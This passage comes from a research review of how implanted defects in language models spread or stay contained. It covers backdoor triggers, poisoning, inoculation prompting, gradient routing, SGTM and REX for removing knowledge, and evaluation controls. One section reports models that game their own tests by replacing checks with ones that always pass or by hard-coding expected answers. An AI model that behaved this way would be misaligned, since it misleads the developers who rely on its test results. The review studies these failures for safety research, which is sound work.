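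#### When dilution makes the trigger stronger

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which mixing in benign data increased misalignment. They trained Qwen3-8B on examples of gaming a grading rule, each with a system prompt that asked for this behaviour. When they used only these examples, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions under the same prompt were misaligned, about the same as before training. When they replaced 80% of the examples with normal answers under an ordinary prompt, the rate rose to 15.7% under the original prompt but did not change under the ordinary one.

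Their explanation is that the harmful examples always contain both the task and the trigger, so the data cannot show which one the bad behaviour depends on. In a simple regression model, the bias toward small weights then assigns most of the effect to the task. Clean examples of the same task rule out the task as the cause, which leaves the trigger.

Saxena's models learned their trigger without any such contrast. The amount and strength of the harmful data may explain the difference. In another experiment by Clarke and colleagues, the training data were lists of numbers written by a model that had been told to answer in German. Gemma-3-4b-it did not learn to answer in German from a small set of these lists alone, but with 100,000 lists it answered 74% of triggered prompts in German in one run. Models may need clean examples only when they would otherwise learn too little from the harmful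 data.

### How close a prompt must be

A trigger that works only word for word would rarely occur by accident, so Saxena tested rewordings of the tag instruction. In Qwen, the misalignment rate was 21.8% with the original instruction, 11.2% with a close paraphrase and 10.0% with a vaguer one. In a second model, the trained trigger was an instruction to begin with "it looks like a duck". The rate was 17.5% with that wording and between 15.0% and 23.8% with versions that mentioned quacking, walking or probably being a duck.

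Saxena concludes that the models respond to the meaning of a trigger, but they could have learned specific words instead, as Lelle's adapters learned "RFC" or "per". All the paraphrases of the first instruction name the same two tags, and all the versions of the second contain the word "duck". Testing a paraphrase without the shared words, and an unrelated instruction that contains them, would distinguish between the two explanations.

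Results from inoculation prompting also count against a simple rule based on meaning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers matching Hitler's biography, with a system prompt that told it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Under that prompt, the model nearly always called itself Hitler when asked its name. A prompt to be funny when role-playing had the same effect up to 90% of the time in some training runs and never in others. Even a prompt that forbade unexpected characters could produce this answer. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word as part of the training prompt. Negating the prompt or replacing the word with English synonyms often still produced misaligned answers, and results again varied widely between seeds.

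Similarity to the training examples predicts misalignment better when it is measured in the model's activations than in the prompt's text. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen2.5 models on five kinds of harmful advice under a prompt calling the model malicious and evil. The 7B models were misaligned 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% with the training prompt. For a range of other prompts, they compared the activations just before the answer with the average activations on the training examples. The rank correlation between this similarity and the misalignment rate was 0.89 for the 7B models and 0.77 for the 14B models. For text similarity, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.51.

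They chose the layer that gave the highest correlation, which may have inflated the first pair of figures, and a correlation does not show that the similar activations cause the behaviour. The method could still be useful to an evaluator who has the training data and access to the model's activations. Ranking many candidate prompts by how close their activations are to those of the training data takes much less work than generating and judging answers to all of them, and the closest prompts are the most promising to test.

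### What a clean test result can mean

A model with a low misalignment rate on standard questions may have a narrow harmful behaviour, or a broad one that appears only with a cue. The difference matters most when the cue is common in the prompts the model receives. Suppose a model gives misaligned answers to 22% of prompts that contain a coding template and to no prompts without it. If 1% of a general chat service's prompts contain the template, about 0.2% of all answers will be misaligned. On a programming service that puts the template in every prompt, the rate will be 22%.

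Comparisons between defences have the same problem. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* examines seven inoculation set-ups and warns that a defence may make the test prompts less similar to the training prompts. A drop in misalignment may then come from that mismatch rather than a change in what the model has learned.

Two checks can expose hidden spread. An evaluator can add cues from the training data to the general questions and give the same questions to a model trained on clean data, as Dubiński and colleagues did using a model trained on secure code. Someone with access to the weights can also scale up the trained change, which revealed general misalignment in the model Soligo and Turner trained with a weaker penalty. Neither check can rule out misbehaviour triggered by an untested cue, and Dubiński and colleagues think an outsider who has not seen the harmful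 data is unlikely to guess the right cue.

Soligo and Turner's models trained with a strong KL penalty are the best candidates for a truly smaller blast radius, because they passed the scaling test. Dubiński and colleagues did not test KL penalties. Asking Soligo and Turner's models the general questions with a medical theme, such as how to make money quickly in a hospital, would be a harder test of whether the harm is confined to medical advice.

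## Networks trained to store a behaviour in one removable part

The experiments so far began with a defect and measured what else it changed. Some researchers instead train a network to store chosen material in one part, then remove that part and measure how much of the material remains. Material that remains because other weights also learned it is called leakage. If leakage is low, deleting the part removes nearly all of the material.

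### Gradient routing

For each training example, a model first makes a prediction (the forward pass). The training algorithm then works back from the error to find out how each weight should move (the backward pass). Ordinarily, every example can move every weight. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the forward pass as it is but restricts the backward pass according to the kind of example. For a unit with activation a, the restriction is

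output = m × a + (1 − m) × frozen(a)

Here frozen(a) has the same value as a, but the training algorithm treats it as a constant. The unit's output is the same whether the mask m is 1 or 0, but the example can change the weights that feed the unit only if m is 1.

Cloud and colleagues use Expand, Route, Ablate to remove knowledge from a language model. They add new neurons to some layers before training. During training, selected words in the target material update the new neurons, while masks largely or wholly stop those words from updating the original neurons in the same layers. Ordinary text can update both. After training, they delete the new neurons.

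Their largest test, on a model with 0.7 billion weights, assigned 20 virology words, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the model's loss (its average prediction error) by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the immediate damage was not confined to virology. To see how easily the knowledge came back, the experimenters then fine-tuned the model briefly on ordinary text and retrained it on two hazardous examples. The loss was still 0.182 above its original value on hazardous text, compared with 0.032 on ordinary text. Excluding the 20 words from the calculation reduced the first figure only to 0.171, so the deleted neurons held more than those words.

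Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once the chosen part contains features that help predict related text, it reduces the model's error on that text, which leaves less for other weights to learn. In another test, they routed only the word "California" to one coordinate of the residual stream, and words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same coordinate. Absorption matters because labels are never complete. If it works, unlabelled target material should still end up mostly in the removable part.

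### Measuring leakage with a second language

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). It masks the gradients of the weights themselves instead of the activations. The older masks also blocked learning signals on their way to earlier layers, and they left some weights in the masked layers open to target text. The two methods allow the following updates:

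| Training text | Gradient routing | SGTM |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as target | The removable part, plus some weights the masks do not protect | The removable part only |
| Unlabelled | All weights | All weights |
| Labelled as ordinary | All weights | All weights except the removable part, which is switched off |

Shilov and colleagues measured leakage by training models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the material to remove. The largest model had 64 million weights, and its removable part was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 feed-forward neurons in each layer. The researchers left some of the Spanish text unlabelled so that it could update any weight, and they deleted the removable part after training.

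They also trained ordinary models on all the English text plus varying amounts of Spanish, which showed how much Spanish a model must read to reach a given loss. This gives

leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss / unlabelled Spanish tokens

With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the removal, it predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage, which is the ratio of the second number to the first, was about 0.007. Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Filtering, which deletes the labelled Spanish and trains normally on everything else, has a leakage of 1 by definition. Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, though all of these are tiny by current standards.

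Leakage may be somewhat higher than measured. Deleting part of a network can make it assign extremely low probabilities to certain words even if it retains much of what it learned about them. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other results, but not in the leakage measurement. Two languages are also unusually easy to separate, because they share few words.

#### Biology in Wikipedia

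A harder test removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. An automatic classifier labelled whole articles, and those it labelled as biology made up 3.7% of the text. Other articles also contain some biology, so the labels have natural errors. The leakage ratio can't be calculated because nobody knows how much biology those articles contain.

Shilov and colleagues compared a model trained with SGTM against two models trained on filtered data. One filter removed the biology articles, and the other also removed those on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The SGTM model predicted biology text worse than both filtered models, as intended, and its loss on the neighbouring subjects fell between theirs. Its loss on general subjects was slightly higher than an unfiltered model's, a difference equivalent to training with about 5% less compute.

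They then retrained each model on biology until it matched the unfiltered model. SGTM and the strictly filtered model each needed 92 million biology tokens, and the less strictly filtered model needed 85 million. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles the activations produced by hazardous text, needed only 13 million. This is good evidence that SGTM had kept biology out of the remaining weights rather than just suppressing it. Its small lead over the less strictly filtered model is less meaningful, because when that model started from an equally high general loss, the lead disappeared late in retraining.

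A model can also do fairly well on a subject it has never been trained on, so not all the ability that remains after a removal is leakage. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) expresses performance as the share of an ordinary model's training compute needed to reach the same loss. In one example, a model scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines after losing the module for them, while a model trained without any such stories scored 0.65. The remaining ability could therefore have come entirely from other stories.

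They also trained larger models with removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When half the training data had no labels, their method scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering. With complete labels, it performed similarly to filtering in models of up to 5 billion weights. They did not test whether later instruction or safety training would weaken the separation.

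### Moving knowledge that a model already has

These methods control learning from the start, whereas most models have already learned hazardous material and stored it throughout their weights. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move such knowledge into new experts in a trained MoE model. Their method, REX, has five steps:

1. In each MoE layer, find the eight experts that hazardous text uses most relative to ordinary text. Add copies of them as new experts and weaken the originals.
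2. Train on both kinds of text, letting hazardous text update only the new experts and ordinary text only the original ones. Both can update the router.
3. Switch off the new experts while the model processes ordinary text, and train the router to send hazardous text to them and ordinary text elsewhere.
4. Delete the new experts.
5. Apply a light RMU cleanup to some of the remaining weights.

The main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology where guessing scores 25%. The results for Intern-S2, a model with 256 routed experts per layer, were:

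| Version of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untouched | 83.4% |
| Gradient masking alone, new experts deleted | 68.4% |
| All relocation steps, new experts deleted | 64.3% |
| Full method, including cleanup | 29.6% |
| Cleanup alone, without relocation | 33.3% |

Gradient masking was much less effective here than in models trained with it from the start. It controls where new learning is stored but does not erase what the original experts, attention layers and shared experts already store. Even with all the relocation steps, the model kept about two thirds of its above-chance accuracy after the new experts were removed. The cleanup accounts for most of the drop, and on its own it worked almost as well as the full method.

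The two models diverged after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of general instructions that excluded life science. The model given only the cleanup rose from 33.3% to 81.0% accuracy, close to the untouched model. The full-method model rose from 29.6% to 64.6%, almost exactly its accuracy before the cleanup. Qwen3.5 showed the same pattern, but in Gemma 4 more of the cleanup's effect survived. In Intern-S2, then, the lasting reduction came from deleting the experts. Jin and colleagues reduced accuracy further, to 55.0%, by putting the new experts back before fine-tuning, so that they could absorb relearned hazardous knowledge, and deleting them again afterwards.

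A placebo test confirmed that the choice of experts mattered. Before the cleanup, with its new experts in place, the model scored 79.4%. Deleting the new experts lowered the score to 64.3%, whereas deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts lowered it only to 78.9%, averaged over five random choices. Scores on MMLU, the broad exam, were about the same after either deletion.

The full method also lowered scores outside the target, mostly on subjects close to it. Intern-S2 scored 68.2% on MMLU's biology and health subjects after the full method, compared with 85.8% after the cleanup alone. On all other subjects, it scored 83.2% after the full method and 84.2% after the cleanup alone.

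### When the rest of the network depends on the removed part

*Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) found that storing material in one part of a network does not make that part safe to remove. The researchers wanted a model to forget particular texts it had memorised, so they trained it on 20,000 children's stories seen once and 100 stories repeated 128 times. Training on the repeated stories updated only one group of feed-forward neurons, and training on the stories seen once updated only the rest.

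The model learned general language more slowly than an ordinary one, even with all its neurons in place, because most of its neurons could not learn from the repeated stories. Deleting the memorisation neurons then made it worse at predicting new stories, and the damage was greater the longer the model had trained.

The masks separated the updates, but both groups of neurons still contributed to every prediction. Suppose the correct output for an ordinary story is 10 and the memorisation neurons contribute 3. Training corrects the error in the total, so the other neurons learn to supply 7. Deleting the memorisation neurons then leaves 7 instead of 10, even though ordinary stories never changed those neurons. Ghosal and colleagues call this co-adaptation. For a simple two-layer linear network, they proved that deleting the memorisation neuron does not give the same network as never training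 on the memorised example.

Memorization sinks let all the stories update a large shared group of neurons. Each story also switches on its own fixed set of neurons from a second pool, while the rest of that pool stays off. The shared neurons can't come to depend on any one set because it is usually off. With the whole second pool deleted, the model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model. Its loss on the repeated stories rose from near zero to about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorised them, so some memorisation remained in the shared neurons.

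SGTM and REX have a similar safeguard, since both process some ordinary text with the removable part switched off. This probably helps explain why deleting REX's new experts lowered Intern-S2's MMLU score by only 0.9 points, while deleting neurons in the original virology experiment hurt performance on ordinary text so much. Co-adaptation is also a reason to use a placebo location when silencing experts to trace a backdoor.

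### Capabilities and dispositions

Most of these experiments concern knowledge, but a harmful defect may instead be a tendency to use ordinary knowledge badly. Cloud and colleagues distinguish a capability, the processing a model needs to do something, from a disposition, the processing that determines whether the model does it. For example, a security researcher and a criminal hacker share many capabilities but differ in disposition.

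Cloud and colleagues expect that a hazardous capability will be hard to isolate because it overlaps with useful ones, but that developers can safely continue training the model once it is removed. They expect that a disposition should be easier to isolate, but that further training could bring it back. The remaining network must also work in situations that the removed part used to handle.

One test of storing a behaviour in a removable part used a small agent that moved around a grid containing a diamond and a ghost. The agent had two experts, one for each. When a label showed whether the agent had reached the diamond or the ghost, only the corresponding expert learned from that attempt. With the ghost expert switched off, the agent almost never headed for the ghost alone, but it still walked onto the ghost when it stood on the shortest path to the diamond. Nothing had taught it to avoid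 the ghost, so this behaviour is not necessarily leakage.

#### A tendency to cheat

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied the method to reward hacking, where a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. They gave every layer of Qwen3-8B two adapters made of extra feed-forward neurons, one permanent and one removable, and trained the model on arithmetic puzzles. The model had to return a solution and the code that tested it, so it could cheat by changing the test. When a monitor detected cheating, that attempt updated only the removable adapter. Other attempts updated both adapters, and separate programming problems with no opportunity to cheat updated only the permanent one.

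With both adapters in place, the model replaced the test with one that always passes in up to 38% of attempts. After one adapter was removed, the model's total cheating rate was 1.6%, compared with 4.7% before this training. This result depended on the routing. In a control run where both adapters learned from every attempt, removing one left a rate of about 22%.

Ward and colleagues also tested for spread to other tasks:

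| Rate of cheating | HumanEval | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| Before the puzzle training | 1.4% | 11.5% |
| Both adapters in place | 8.7% | 39.6% |
| Removable adapter deleted | 1.2% | 9.9% |

Both are sets of programming problems. On LeetCode, the model mostly cheated by writing the expected answers into its code, which was impossible in the puzzles. The tendency to cheat had therefore spread to a different task and a new method, and deleting the adapter removed that cheating too. The permanent adapter was trained on honest LeetCode problems, which may have helped. HumanEval avoids this problem, but its rates with both adapters varied widely between training runs.

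The spread also depended on the task's format. Ward and colleagues tried five prompts that differed more from the puzzle format. On four of them, the model with both adapters had a cheating rate within about 2 points of its original rate.

### Leakage and the spread of a harmful tendency

Low leakage does not imply a small blast radius, because leakage is what remains after the part is removed, while blast radius depends on what the part does when it is in place. The cheating adapter held nearly all of the learned tendency and still affected tasks outside its training. By contrast, one of Lelle's backdoor adapters responded only to close variants of its trigger, even though the adapters changed matrices in every layer.

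Leakage of knowledge is also a poor guide to leakage of a tendency, because a tendency can take far fewer examples to learn. A model that has effectively read 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish may know very little Spanish, but Lelle implanted a backdoor that always worked with 25 poisoned examples. If a tendency leaked at the same rate of 0.7%, about 3,700 unlabelled examples would have the effect of those 25. No one has shown that tendencies leak at this rate, and the evidence that absorption works for them is weak. In the Spanish experiment, unlabelled target text produced the strongest relative updates in the removable part, but Ward and colleagues did not find a similarly clear separation between their adapters in small exploratory tests.

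A tendency may also remain after the part is removed and appear only when a cue is present. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter on an unwanted trait, froze it while a second adapter learned a task from mixed data, and then discarded the first. Versions that preserved more of the wanted behaviour generally suppressed the unwanted trait less well and left more of these backdoors.

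Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on recorded programming sessions, half of which contained cheating. Their tests included prompts that explicitly told the model to cheat. On these prompts, the model trained with routing cheated on none of 99 tasks after they deleted the removable adapter. The model trained without routing cheated on about 80%, while the untrained model and one trained only on honest sessions each cheated on about 30%. Routing thus reduced cheating below its original level, whereas removing a learned tendency should only restore that level. One possible explanation is co-adaptation, in which the permanent adapter may have learned on honest examples to counteract the removable adapter's push towards cheating. That opposing push would remain after the removable adapter was deleted. Ward and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they trained only one model with each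 method.

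## Controls that separate the defect's effects from those of training

Implanting a defect by training also changes the model in ways unrelated to the defect. Hunter and colleagues made the most systematic measurements of these changes. They pushed models towards one trait at a time and measured the effect on all the others.

### Training on nothing in particular

The experiment covered 24 traits, such as narcissism, sycophancy, cooperation and power-seeking, with at least 100 test questions for each. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (before training as an assistant) and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. The methods for strengthening a trait were an instruction in the system prompt, eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 example answers, and reinforcement learning that rewarded the trait, though not every method suited every model. A judge scored the answers to each trait's questions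 from 0 to 100.

The spillover score first converts each judge score s into

value(s) = ln((s + 0.5) / (100.5 − s))

and then compares averages over the questions for trait B:

spillover from A to B = (average value for B after training towards A − average value before) / spread of B

The spread is the standard deviation of these values across the original model and all its altered versions. The logarithm stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 90 to 99 counts nearly six times as much as a rise from 50 to 59.

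Hunter and colleagues found a median ratio of off-target to on-target change of 0.27. The ratio stayed between 0.20 and 0.31 when they separated the results by method, by model and by whether they were raising or lowering a trait. Part of the off-target change did not depend on which trait they targeted. They also trained three copies of each model on data built in the same way but meant to bring out "nothing in particular". In Qwen3.5-9B, this neutral training shifted traits about half as much as the typical off-target change. For example, the model's responses became slightly more compliant with harmful requests and showed less care for the user.

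They define drift as the average change in a trait across all the runs that targeted something else. To see how much drift explains, they predicted each fine-tuning run's effect on a trait from the other runs' average effect on it, ignoring what the run was training. These predictions had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the measured spillover, compared with 0.34 for predictions from the neutral runs. A study that trains a single defect and compares the result with the original model would count all this drift as blast radius. In Qwen3.5-9B, drift pointed strongly towards the base version, as if almost any fine-tuning undid some of the model's training as an assistant.

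Activations showed a similar pattern in an earlier version of the experiment. The average activation shifts from 24 fine-tuning runs all had positive cosine similarity with one another, and a single shared direction accounted for about half of each shift's length.

The study has only one run for each combination of trait, method and model, so some of the differences may be chance. One judge scored everything, although a second judge agreed well on a sample of 1,200 answers, with a rank correlation of 0.92 overall and 0.69 for the trait they agreed on least. The training data never shows one trait in isolation. A narcissistic answer may also be overconfident and unkind. If so, the model learns those traits directly, and they only look like spillover.

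Shared features of the data could also produce drift. When Hunter and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on neutral answers written by another model, its traits moved towards those of the writer. The correlation was 0.90 for answers from Qwen3-8B and 0.71 for those from GPT-4.1-mini, but only 0.38 for those from Nemotron, which could be chance. The harmless data in a control run should therefore come from the same writer as the harmful data.

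### Controls on the training data

Matched clean training tests whether any training with the same settings would have had the same effect. BadMoE used this control, and Domingues and colleagues used it on a much larger scale. For 12 of their 13 harmful datasets, they trained a second adapter on the same prompts with good answers. The mean shift across the eight behaviours was 0.233 after harmful training and −0.023 after control training, including the controls for the thirteenth dataset.

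The thirteenth control, secure code, had the same subject and format as the insecure code but different prompts. In Ministral-3-14B it produced a shift of 0.275, while no other control in any model exceeded 0.090. Some of the apparent effect of insecure code on that model may therefore come from fine-tuning on any code.

A clean run can end up better or worse than the original model, so a report should give all three results. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment on GPT-4o, the scores were:

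| Test | Original model | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 75.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% |
| Machiavelli (ethical behaviour when rewards tempt otherwise) | 84.6% | 80.8% | 66.9% |

Training on insecure code lowered the TruthfulQA score by 12 points relative to the original model and by 19.5 relative to the clean run. On Machiavelli, the loss was larger relative to the original model (about 18 points) than to the clean run (about 14).

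Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models that were better aligned at the start lost more alignment after training on insecure code, with a correlation of −0.60. When they applied the same control and measured the loss against the secure-code run instead, the correlation was only −0.15 and no longer significant. Well-aligned models may lose more from fine-tuning of any kind.

Even if a model gives clean answers to familiar questions, the harmful data may have disturbed it by being unusual rather than by being harmful. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Position* by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on harmless but odd material. Of the model's coherent answers, 5.9% counted as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on scatological humour. If a harmful dataset produced 6% in the same set-up, that would be weak evidence that its harmfulness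 caused the misalignment. For a local defect, the odd data has to be trained into the same weights as the harmful data, because some parts of a network may be sensitive to any change.

Data that looks harmless can still have harmful effects. In Hunter and colleagues' study, fine-tuning on cooperative answers raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations. An evaluator who used such answers as the clean control would subtract this increase from the defective model's result and underestimate the defect's effect.

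### Controls on the location

If a defect in one expert has few off-target effects, its location may not be the reason. Training the same harmful examples into a placebo location would show whether another part of the network gives the same result. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they placed backdoors in both rarely and frequently used experts.

Most placebo tests change the location of a later intervention but not the location of the training. In Haseeb and Tahir's experiment, intervening on the selected attention heads had more effect than intervening on any of the ten random sets, though for the medical model the 95% interval for the advantage over the random average ran from 1.7 to 20.2 points. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* found that zeroing the weights it had identified reduced emergent misalignment, while zeroing randomly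 chosen weights did not.

Measurements of side effects also need a control. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) added a steering vector to a small model's activations at five strengths and measured the resulting KL divergence. At a strength of 20, the steering vector caused a divergence of 0.076, and a matched vector in a random direction caused 0.041. Across all five strengths, the random vector had between 54% and 60% of the steering vector's effect, so more than half of the measured side effect might have come from disturbing the activations, regardless of direction.

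Training the whole network on the same harmful data tests whether the effects would have stayed narrow even without confining the change to part of the network. If 2% of answers are misaligned when training changes one layer and 20% when it changes every layer, confining the change probably helped. If both rates are 2%, the one-layer result is no evidence of containment. The Nemotron experiment had this problem, because full fine-tuning on insecure code had as little effect as training an adapter. The comparison can also rule out an explanation for spread, as it did when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze the later layers and misalignment still returned.

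A claim that experts contain damage also needs an ordinary model of comparable ability, trained in the same way. Without one, differences in size or safety training can be mistaken for an effect of sparsity, as in the dispute over emergent misalignment in MoE models. Matching the number of weights isn't enough, because a less able model may learn the harmful behaviour less well. *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision* (2026) made a closer match on a small scale by attaching an ordinary classifier and two kinds of expert classifier to the same type of image network. The resulting models had similar numbers of weights and performed comparably on new images. The study implanted no defect, but models matched this way would be well suited to such a test.

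### Equal on-target strength

The experimenter has to check separately that the model learned the harmful behaviour, and learned it as well as the comparison model did, because a defect that was barely learned will look contained. This control is the easiest to miss because none of the others reveals a weakly learned defect. The defective model will behave like the clean one, the result will be the same in every location and with every seed, the judges will agree, and the answers will be coherent.

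Domingues and colleagues made such a check for the two datasets that train a behaviour EMERGE measures. The table compares the shift in the trained behaviour with each model's mean off-target shift over all 13 datasets:

| Model | Hallucination after hallucination training | Sycophancy after sycophancy training | Mean off-target shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.995 | 0.675 | 0.565 |
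| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.974 | 0.224 | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.831 | 0.455 | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.479 | 0.832 | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.672 | 0.263 | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.930 | 0.535 | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.010 | 0.053 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.000 | −0.001 | 0.001 |

The two models that looked most resistant to spread are the two that hardly showed the trained behaviours. But the check for those behaviours was rough, with only 23 questions for hallucination and 71 for sycophancy, all on subjects absent from the training data. Qwen3.8-27B's adapters converged in training, so it may have learned to hallucinate only on the subjects it trained on, which would be real containment. New questions on those subjects would show whether it did. Gemma-4-31B's large shift in deception shows that at least some of its training had an effect.

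Weak learning can also look like good containment in ordinary fine-tuning. *PG-SFT* (2026) compared ways of training models to act as agents. One existing method, PSFT, limits how much training can change the model. It preserved more of the models' other abilities than any other existing method tested, but was also among the worst at teaching the target task. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) selects training examples that should cause little off-target change, and in one setting this somewhat reduced accuracy on the target task, medical exam questions. Neither result shows which method would do less damage at equal target performance.

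Dividing off-target by on-target change helps, but only if the two rise in proportion. Suppose harmful training across a whole network produces these rates as it proceeds:

| Checkpoint | On-target | Off-target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 1% |
| 3 | 60% | 6% |
| 4 | 80% | 16% |

Training only one layer on the same data ends at 40% on-target and 1% off-target. The whole-network model had exactly the same rates at checkpoint 2, so confining the change to one layer had only weakened the learning. Comparing only the final models would be misleading. Their ratios of off-target to on-target rates are 0.2 for the whole network and 0.025 for the layer, which makes the layer seem to contain the harm eight times better.

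A fairer comparison therefore plots off-target against on-target change at many strengths. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) did this for methods that steer a model by changing its activations. It combined eleven side effects into one score and found that they generally grew as the steering became more effective. No activation method was consistently better than asking for the behaviour in the prompt over this wider set of side effects.

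An experimenter can also adjust the strength until the on-target effects match. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) added a vector to the activations to try to match the effect of a prompt that puts a simulated person into an emotional state. For gratitude, the weakest dose of the vector had less effect than the prompt and the strongest had more, so a match lay between them. For a feeling of lacking control, even the weakest dose was too strong, so a fair comparison would have needed lower doses.

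Leaving out failed runs is only a partial remedy. Hunter and colleagues excluded 24 of 240 runs because the targeted trait had moved by less than 0.2 standard deviations in the intended direction. The remaining runs still differed in strength, and stronger ones tended to have more spillover (rank correlation of 0.45).

### Several doses, checkpoints and seeds

Testing a defect at only one strength can overstate or understate how far its effects spread. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) weakened four harmful adapters by mixing each with an unrelated benign adapter of matched size. Broad misalignment disappeared faster than the narrow harmful behaviour, so a diluted adapter could pass a test for broad misalignment and still give bad medical advice.

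In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), by contrast, some side effects were worst with the least fine-tuning data. The experimenters fine-tuned a driving model trained in simulation on 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 frames of real driving. After 1,000 frames, it reacted 2.4 times as strongly to darkened images as before fine-tuning and 3.4 times as strongly to compressed ones. Its error on turns was 15% higher than before with 1,000 frames but 21% lower with 20,000, so a small pilot run would have given the wrong sign for the larger run's effect on turns.

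Testing checkpoints throughout training, rather than only the final model, shows when each effect appears. In Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, broad misalignment from insecure code usually appeared after the model had done most of its learning on the insecure-code task. But in one run on Llama-3.1-70B, the model had made no measurable progress on that task by step 12 of 40, the last checkpoint before its TruthfulQA score fell significantly.

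Chance differences between training runs could also explain the result, and only repeated runs can address this. Of the 11 open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested with two seeds, three became significantly more misaligned with only one of the seeds. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the second seed left the secure-code version significantly less aligned than the insecure-code version. Testing one trained model on more questions does not reduce this uncertainty. EMERGE gives a 95% interval of 0.213 to 0.225 for Gemma-3-12B's mean shift, but that interval covers only the choice of test questions, and a second training run could produce a shift well outside it.

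### A second judge and a coherence check

The choice of judge can change a misalignment rate several times over. When Gupta and colleagues re-scored identical sets of answers with different judges and slightly different rules for scores exactly on the threshold, the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A difference of this size between two studies may therefore come entirely from the scoring. Comparisons within one study are safer because the same judge scores both sides. EMERGE's two judges ranked the eight models in the same order.

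Two judges can still share errors, and the best protection against this is a sample of human labels. On deception, where EMERGE found its largest shifts, the judges' agreement with human labels (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.44 and 0.36, compared with 0.61 and 0.68 on sycophancy. These figures are imprecise because they are based on about 22 labelled answers per behaviour.

Coherence checks separate harmful behaviour from a general breakdown. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a judge that is asked whether a text endorses harm may mark gibberish as harmful because it contains no refusal. Counting only coherent answers avoids this error but can make a breakdown look like a recovery. When the experimenters added a misalignment vector at increasing strength, the share of answers that were both coherent and misaligned rose and then fell, because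 by then the model could hardly write.

Suppose 80 of 100 answers are coherent and 20 of those are misaligned. At a higher dose, only 10 of 100 are coherent and 5 of those are misaligned. Coherent misaligned answers have fallen from 20% to 5% of all answers but risen from 25% to 50% of coherent answers. Reporting both rates with the number of coherent answers keeps either rate from misleading readers.

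A model can also write fluently after losing knowledge or skill, and its mistakes may then be scored as hallucination or deception. Domingues and colleagues therefore tested science knowledge, maths and instruction-following as well. Changes in these scores correlated only weakly with the shifts in behaviour (no stronger than −0.27). But Ministral-3-14B, which had the largest shift of any model, lost 6.7 points on average, so some of its shift may reflect lost ability.

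### Rival explanations and their controls

| Control | Rival explanation it removes | Study that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Matched clean training | Any training with these settings would have this effect | Domingues and colleagues |
| Unusual harmless data in the same location | Any unfamiliar data would have this effect | Gupta and colleagues (not as a test of location) |
| Same harmful data in a placebo location | The result would be the same anywhere in the network | Wang and colleagues (frequently and rarely used experts) |
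| Same harmful data across the whole network | The data would have stayed narrow anyway | Ustaomeroglu and Qu (with and without later layers frozen) |
| Ordinary model of comparable ability | Size or ability, not the use of experts, explains the result | *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision* (no defect) |
| Equal on-target strength | The defect barely took hold | *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* |
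| Several doses | The result holds only at one strength | *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* |
| Several checkpoints | The result holds only at one point in training | Schreiber and Goldstein |
| Several seeds | The runs differ by chance | Schreiber and Goldstein |
| Second judge | One judge's habits produced the result | Hunter and colleagues |
| Coherence check | The model has broken down | *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* |

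## How much a finding of no spread can show, with a worked design

Even with all of these controls, finding no significant difference between the defective model and the clean one does not show that the defect is contained, because a study with too little data can give the same result.

### Testing for equivalence

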